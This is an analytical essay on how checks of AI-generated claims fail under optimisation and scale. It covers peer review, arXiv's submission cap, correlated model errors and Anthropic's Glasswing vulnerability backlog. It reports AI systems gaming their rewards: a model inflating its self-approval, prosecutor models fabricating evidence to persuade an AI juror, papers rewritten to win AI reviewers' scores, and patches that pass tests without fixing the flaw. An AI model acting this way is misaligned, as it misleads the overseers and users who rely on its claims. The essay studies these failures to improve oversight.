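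Most of AlphaBet's improvement seems to come from stating better probabilities rather than finding better evidence. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. When the researchers had the same model read the articles that the trained model had found, scores improved by only 0.011 to 0.016. The market remained more accurate than the trained model. On Forecast-Dojo, the trained model typically gave the true outcome about two thirds of the probability that traders had given it.

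The best AI forecasters aren't yet built by training on outcomes, either. Mantic's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports that the most successful systems in tournaments had combined general-purpose models with software that gathers relevant information.

A single outcome is also a noisy verdict on a forecast. If an unlikely event happens, a reckless forecast of 90% scores higher than a careful one of 30%. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding forecasts this way can teach a model to produce reasoning that merely rationalises the outcome. Still, a persuasive argument can't change who won an election, so outcomes are much harder to exploit than raters.

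### When the reward undoes the check

In the first section's example, three independent checks together missed 34% of false claims and rejected 14% of true ones. With 10% of claims false to begin with, about 4% of the accepted claims were false. Now suppose a developer uses these checks as a reward and the model learns which falsehoods pass. If the checks then miss 90% of its false claims, the false share of accepted claims is

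(0.1 × 0.90) / (0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.86) ≈ 10.4%.

This is slightly worse than having no check, and readers learn nothing useful from a claim's acceptance. The checks haven't changed and would still catch 66% of the old falsehoods, so retesting them on old claims wouldn't reveal the problem.

Zhou (2026) found something very similar in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A small model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and trained on those judgments. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. It accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards, and about 96% of correct answers both times. The odds that an approved answer was correct were therefore about 1.5 times the odds for all answers before training, but less than 1.1 times afterwards. When Zhou rewarded agreement with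 the answer key instead, approval did not inflate and accuracy rose slightly.

When models from three different companies all had to approve an answer, 55% of the wrong answers still got through. However, Zhou had suppressed the answering model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The gap between approval and accuracy can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, and it was much smaller for models that were usually right. Training on approval is therefore most dangerous on subjects where the model is often wrong, and the developer may not know which subjects those are when the claims are superhuman.

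In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) observed the same problem with arguments. They trained models to prosecute historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and rewarded them for how far they moved an AI juror towards conviction. The prosecutors were supposed to use only the evidence on record, but when the juror started at 10% for conviction, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The AI model that played the juror identified these fabrications when asked to audit the transcripts. Sound logical arguments also tended to persuade the juror, but the reward did not favour them over fabrications.

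Not all of these fabrications were deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked the prosecutor models about their own invented claims, later versions were worse at recognising the claims as false. Training the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. The best results came from combining instructions on acceptable methods, a few honest examples and penalties for misconduct, though there was still a trade-off between honesty and persuasiveness. The penalties were practical because each case had a fixed list of evidence, which most AI claims about the world lack.

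Optimising a text against a checker can have similar effects without any training. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, had an AI system revise the presentation of more than 500 papers in response to AI reviewers' comments, without changing the data or results. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found an average gain of 0.45 points after a single AI rewrite of 60 conference papers, although many of the changes added interpretations the results did not support. Clearer writing may justify a slightly higher score, but it does not strengthen a paper's evidence. Human reviewers might be harder to sway.

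### Keeping some verdicts out of training

A developer can detect this problem by keeping some verdicts out of training, as Zhou did with the answer key. The verdicts must be on new claims from the trained model, because old claims won't contain the falsehoods it has learned to get past the check. If the developer audits 500 new claims and 50 are false, those 50 are easily enough to distinguish a check that misses 34% of falsehoods from one that misses 90%. At 25 minutes per claim, each audit of 500 claims would take about 208 hours.

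The audit also has to be stronger than the check that supplied the reward. Community Notes could keep some ratings out of training to find out whether a model had learned to exploit the predictor, but this would not reveal whether the model had learned to mislead the raters, because they would approve the misleading notes in the audit too. To detect that, someone would have to investigate a sample of notes in depth.

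An audit also loses its value if the developer keeps retraining until a model passes. If each bad model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 bad models passes is 64%.

Updating the predictor with verdicts on the model's latest outputs helps, but the developer has to keep doing it. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes training a judge together with a writer of grant abstracts. The judge's accuracy on the writer's current abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on older ones stayed high. Each update takes only computing time with an AI judge, unless the judge is supposed to predict peer reviewers' verdicts, in which case it also needs new reviews.

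The judge can also work out its own answer before comparing it with the model's. In Zhou's experiment, this reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 72% to 1.2%. But the judge could solve those problems, and it would have no reliable answer of its own to compare with a superhuman claim.

In *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) propose occasionally spot-checking evaluators against facts that the developer can verify. They prove that if most evaluators are biased towards a wrong answer, a model that learns to please them keeps losing value by the true standard, however much feedback it gets. Each spot-check multiplies an evaluator's influence by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the size of the evaluator's error and η sets how quickly influence changes. Suppose η is 1, and four biased evaluators are typically off by 0.9 while one honest evaluator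 is off by 0.1. After ten spot-checks, the four biased ones together have about 0.1% of the total influence.

This works only if evaluators who do well on the checkable facts are also reliable on the rest. A reviewer who knows the textbook chemistry of membrane coatings may still be wrong about how long the coatings last in a river.

### Rewards that wait for evidence

A developer can correct the first verdict when more evidence arrives. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for assessments of research proposals, mainly in quantum research. One AI model scores a proposal using only information available when it was written. A second model, which also has information about what happened later, identifies why the score was wrong and revises the scoring instructions. For example, the revision might require stronger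 evidence for a proposal's claim to be new. The researchers reject any revision that reveals later results, and keep the others only if they improve the scoring of proposals set aside for testing.

The corrections are only as reliable as the later evidence, which in this study includes citations and community reactions as well as experimental results. Delay also makes corrections less useful when models change quickly. If a field test takes two years, the developer may have replaced the model by the time the result arrives, although the result could still help train its successor.

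Rewarding claims that replicate would be closer to rewarding truth, but few replications exist. SCORE completed 164 in about seven years, whereas Turtel and colleagues used 110,000 forecasting questions. A developer could replicate a random 1% of a model's claims and multiply those rewards by 100. The average reward would be right, but the training signal would be so noisy that the developer would need about 100 times as many claims, and so about as many replications as without sampling. Rewarding replication would also favour safe claims, since a model can earn the reward by repeating findings that everyone already expects to replicate.

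## Too many claims to check, and AI inside the checking institutions

Few replications exist because each one takes people and months of work. Peer reviewers, judges and volunteer raters are also scarce, and AI models produce claims much faster than their numbers grow. Some of them now use AI to keep up, which could give supposedly separate checks the same blind spots.

### When claims double

Suppose reviewers have 1,000 hours a month and receive 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. An hour of checking catches a false claim 30% of the time. Then the number of claims doubles, while the reviewers still have 1,000 hours. They can check half the claims for an hour each and skip the rest, or spend half an hour on every claim. The table assumes that an error is equally likely to turn up in any minute of checking.

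| | Before | Half the claims skipped | Half an hour per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| False claims | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| False claims caught | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| Catch rate | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| False claims let through | 70 | 170 | 167 |

The catch rate roughly halves whether reviewers spend less time on each claim or skip half of them. They still catch about 30 false claims a month, so they could hardly tell from their own records that anything had changed. But if just reading a claim's evidence takes half an hour, then spending half an hour on each claim catches almost nothing, and skipping half of them is much better.

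*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the largest server for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They almost doubled again in the next two years, growing about 40% a year. If an institution was already at capacity and its work grew at that rate, it would be at capacity again about two years after doubling its staff (ln 2 / ln 1.4 ≈ 2.1). Naito calculates that 30% growth would cancel even a permanent 95% cut in the work in only 11.4 years.

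### arXiv's cap

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced that arXiv would limit each submitter to two papers per month from 1 October 2026. Boboris reported that the server received 40,363 submissions in September, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators. Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improved its moderation and worked out what to expect of people who write with AI.

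*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October. Submissions might have risen further without the cap, so one month's record doesn't show that the cap failed. But the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting. About 21,000 people submitting two papers each would also be enough to reach October's total. The total can keep rising under a per-person cap as AI makes it easier for more people to write papers.

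The cap also holds back some good work. Avasthi (2026) objects that it ties the pace of science to volunteer moderators' time, when researchers with AI tools can get from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers also count towards the cap.

arXiv has tried other measures. In 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review elsewhere. The Decoder notes that arXiv lacks the resources for thorough quality checks of its own, so this moves the work to journals and conferences, which are also short of reviewers. Authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as invented references, now risk a year's suspension, as CERN Courier (2026) reports. Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome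 but unenforceable’* (2026). As with court filings, a paper that misdescribes a real study would probably escape the rule.

### The backlog of software flaws

Security flaws in software should be a favourable case for checking, because a reviewer can often confirm one by running the program and watching it crash. Since April 2026, Anthropic has used its Claude models to look for such flaws in open-source software as part of a programme called Project Glasswing. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the findings and write reports on the real ones for the maintainers, the people who look after the code. The programme's public dashboard, from Anthropic (2026), gives these totals for 2 November:

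| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by the outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step". It sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers directly, without the firms' independent check.

VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted only 217 fixes in the programme's public ledger of individual findings (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). The ledger contained another 4,866 flaws that maintainers had heard about but that were not marked as fixed, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 fixes on Anthropic's dashboard include every flaw for which maintainers have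 released a patch, and only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. VulnCheck also found just 15 new fixes in the ledger since September, while the dashboard's total rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from the 421 recorded in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The ledger therefore seems to understate how much maintainers have fixed, although the higher figure is Anthropic's own.

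Even on Anthropic's figures, the backlog is growing. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, has a copy of the dashboard's numbers for 22 May, when maintainers had received 1,596 reports and patched 97 of the flaws. By November, the patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a patch had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At the average pace since May, about three patches a day, patching these would take almost four years even if no new reports arrived.

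Some of the 4,458 will turn out not to need a patch. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had judged 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six had low severity. The outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers decline to fix. One project can't show how good the reports are overall, but Garrity found a similar gap in severity ratings. Of the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

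In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that lets open-source maintainers request vulnerability reports and sort them themselves. The company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The scanner gets reports to maintainers sooner, but it also leaves them to find the false alarms, when their work was already the slowest stage.

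AI might help write the patches, but Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that two leading models seldom fixed any of six serious, complex flaws completely without breaking something else. The patches often passed the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better, but somebody still has to check their patches.

### AI among the checkers

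Reviewers with too much to read can ask a model to write the review. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated. Such estimates depend on AI-text detection software, which makes mistakes. If the figure is right and these reviews were distributed at random, about one in five papers with four reviews had at least two written by AI. An editor would count those as separate opinions, though they might have come from the same model.

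In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) argues that institutions have long treated competent-looking work as a sign of competence, and that AI makes this unsafe. An editor may not be able to distinguish a review by someone who spent a day on the calculations from one that a model wrote in a minute.

Courts have the same problem. In October 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that their staff had used AI to draft rulings that contained serious errors. An intern used ChatGPT and a law clerk used Perplexity. Both judges withdrew the rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out the errors. These cases don't show how often judges and clerks use AI, because an AI-drafted ruling without obvious mistakes would attract no attention.

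Automated trading in prediction markets is also hard to measure from outside, because a record of trades does not show whether a person or a program placed them. It can be profitable, as it has been for Preseen on Kalshi. In the simple market described earlier, where everyone bets all their money, the price equals the share of the money on "yes". If programs built on one model held 60% of the money and were all confident of the same false claim, the price would be at least 60 cents even if every human trader knew it was false.

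### The same blind spot twice

Suppose two models each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. One writes claims, and the other checks them by working out its own answers. If their errors are independent, the checker is wrong on only 10% of the writer's false claims, so it catches 90% of them. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share it misses is

0.1 + 0.9ρ.

At a correlation of 0.6, the checker misses 64% of the false claims. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this, because the checker still answers 90% of all questions correctly. It also wrongly rejects 4% of true claims instead of 10%, so users might prefer it.

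Correlations of this size are realistic. Kota's correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between models from three different companies would mean catch rates of 42% down to 28%. The most closely correlated juries of related models described earlier, with correlations above 0.94, would catch only about 5% of errors. These correlations come from other tasks, so they are only a rough guide to scientific claims. A checker that reads the cited study may also catch an error it would have made from memory.

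Models share errors partly because they learn from much the same text, as in the earlier example of ten models that all relied on one mistaken article. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, suggests choosing AI reviewers from different operators and model families, and recording each assessment before the reviewers see one another's. This should help, but judging by Kota's figures, switching to another company's model probably removes only part of the correlation between their errors. Giving the checker different evidence, for example by having it rerun the analysis, may help more.

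### Checking evidence instead of predicting scores

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that AI reviewing tools should look for errors rather than learn to predict human reviewers' scores. A tool that only predicts scores produces more verdicts without checking any more claims. The paper proposes that AI run code, test whether it matches the paper under review, and give reviewers evidence they can inspect.

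Their argument rests on a simple model. Let R be the number of claims, C the cost of a decisive check on one of them, and B the total capacity for checking. The share of claims that reviewers can verify is

q = B / (R · C),

up to a maximum of 100%. Reviewers judge the rest by appearances. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is then

1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² · r),

where r compares the variation in the reviewers' errors with the variation in true value. If r is 1 and claims double from a level that reviewers could just handle, q falls to 50% and the correlation to 0.89. (This formula blends the two kinds of score for every paper. If reviewers verify half the papers and judge the others by appearances, the correlation is 0.82.)

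Scores can therefore look fairly reliable after half the checking has disappeared, but researchers' incentives change more quickly. In the model, a researcher divides effort between getting a result right and making it look good. Under one simple assumption about diminishing returns, a researcher who expects half of all claims to be checked does best to spend half the effort on accuracy. If AI writing tools then double the benefit of looking good, that share falls to zero. Nobody has fitted the model to a real conference, so the direction of these effects is more credible than their size.

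The proposal makes sense for errors in numbers and code, which AI can already catch at a high rate. But checking requires evidence, and most of the automated research systems that Ding and colleagues examined did not release what a reviewer would need to repeat a run. Nine of the systems ran the whole research loop by themselves. Only one of those nine had an externally validated check inside the loop, and it was built before language-model agents existed.

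Authors can also game AI checks. Lei You and colleagues cite a 2024 NeurIPS experiment in which an AI assistant helped authors comply with the conference's checklist, but authors could pass the assistant's checks with made-up justifications.

### Charging for human review

Naito proposes rationing reviewers' time without first judging whether a submission is good. People would use up the time the scheme is meant to save if they made that judgment, and using AI would introduce its errors. A formula would estimate the work of reviewing each submission from features that software can count. A patent application with 50 claims, 120 pages and 80 cited references would count as more work than one with three claims and ten pages. The institution would admit only as much work as its reviewers could handle, and anyone could exceed the limit by waiting, with the wait tied to a verified identity.

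In Naito's simulations, work exceeded capacity a median of three years later with the scheme than with improved supervision alone. Naito assumed the ranges of the inputs instead of measuring them, and the advantage disappeared in most simulations if the scheme's effect faded within about six years.

A more basic difficulty is that the length of a superhuman claim is a poor guide to how much work it takes to check. The claim that a membrane coating loses most of its effect within a year fits in one sentence, but testing it requires leaving a coated membrane in a river for a year. Under a formula based on page count, the charge for checking that claim would be very small.

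### Reviewing in exchange for submitting

Törnberg suggests that anyone who submits a paper should have to review other papers. If each paper needs three reviews, a submission could require three credits and a review could earn one. The supply of reviews would then grow as fast as submissions, which hiring reviewers can't guarantee. The credits would belong to the person or organisation operating an AI system, because the system can be copied or replaced.

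But the operator could use the same model to write both papers and superficial reviews. There would be enough reviews, but they might catch very little. Törnberg also expects some participants to collude, and worries that the requirement could keep newcomers out. One remedy is to review a random sample of the reviews. This would be more practical than reviewing all of them, which would take six reviews per paper instead of three.

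An editor could test reviewers more directly by occasionally sending them a paper with planted errors and withholding the credit from those who find none. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI researchers and reviewers that uses reciprocal reviewing, but has not yet reported whether reciprocal reviewing improves the reviews.

### Could checking grow faster than claims?

But AI can also speed up checking. In Naito's own mathematics, work never overtakes capacity if capacity grows at least as fast. This has already happened in formal mathematics, where computers checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day.

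Having AI review papers is also becoming very cheap. Litvak's best AI reviewer cost 30 cents per paper, so reviewing all of arXiv's September submissions would have cost about $12,000. In an October 2026 working paper that Törnberg cites, Gary King and Steven Worthington argue that AI reviews now beat human peer reviews at their best. However, Litvak's reviewer made about 51 comments per paper, which would come to two million for the month. Spending a minute on each would take people more than 34,000 hours. The AI would have to become much better at deciding which comments matter, or people would have to trust it to act on the comments itself.

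Helping human checkers is a more modest plan with better evidence behind it. In Huang and colleagues' study, specialists became far more accurate when AI challenged their verdicts, but they spent two thirds of their time on the first pass, before they had any help. If AI could replace that first pass with no loss of accuracy, the same people could check three times as many claims. At 40% growth a year, the number of claims would triple in a little over three years, cancelling this gain unless the remaining work also became faster.

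Some checks require experiments, and AI can speed up only part of that work. Ding and colleagues describe A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that synthesised dozens of compounds, although other researchers later questioned whether it had identified them correctly. Automated laboratories could test many coatings at once, but testing how a coating performs after a year would still take a year.

Yearly measurements of how much human time it takes to reach a reliable verdict would settle the argument. If claims grow by 40% a year and the number of checkers stays the same, the time per claim has to fall by about 29% a year without lowering the catch rate or raising the false-alarm rate. A conference could test this by planting errors in a sample of papers and recording how many its reviewers found and how long they took. Some of the errors should be mistakes that current AI models have actually made,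 because an AI reviewer could catch errors invented by people and still miss the ones it shares with the AI that wrote the paper.
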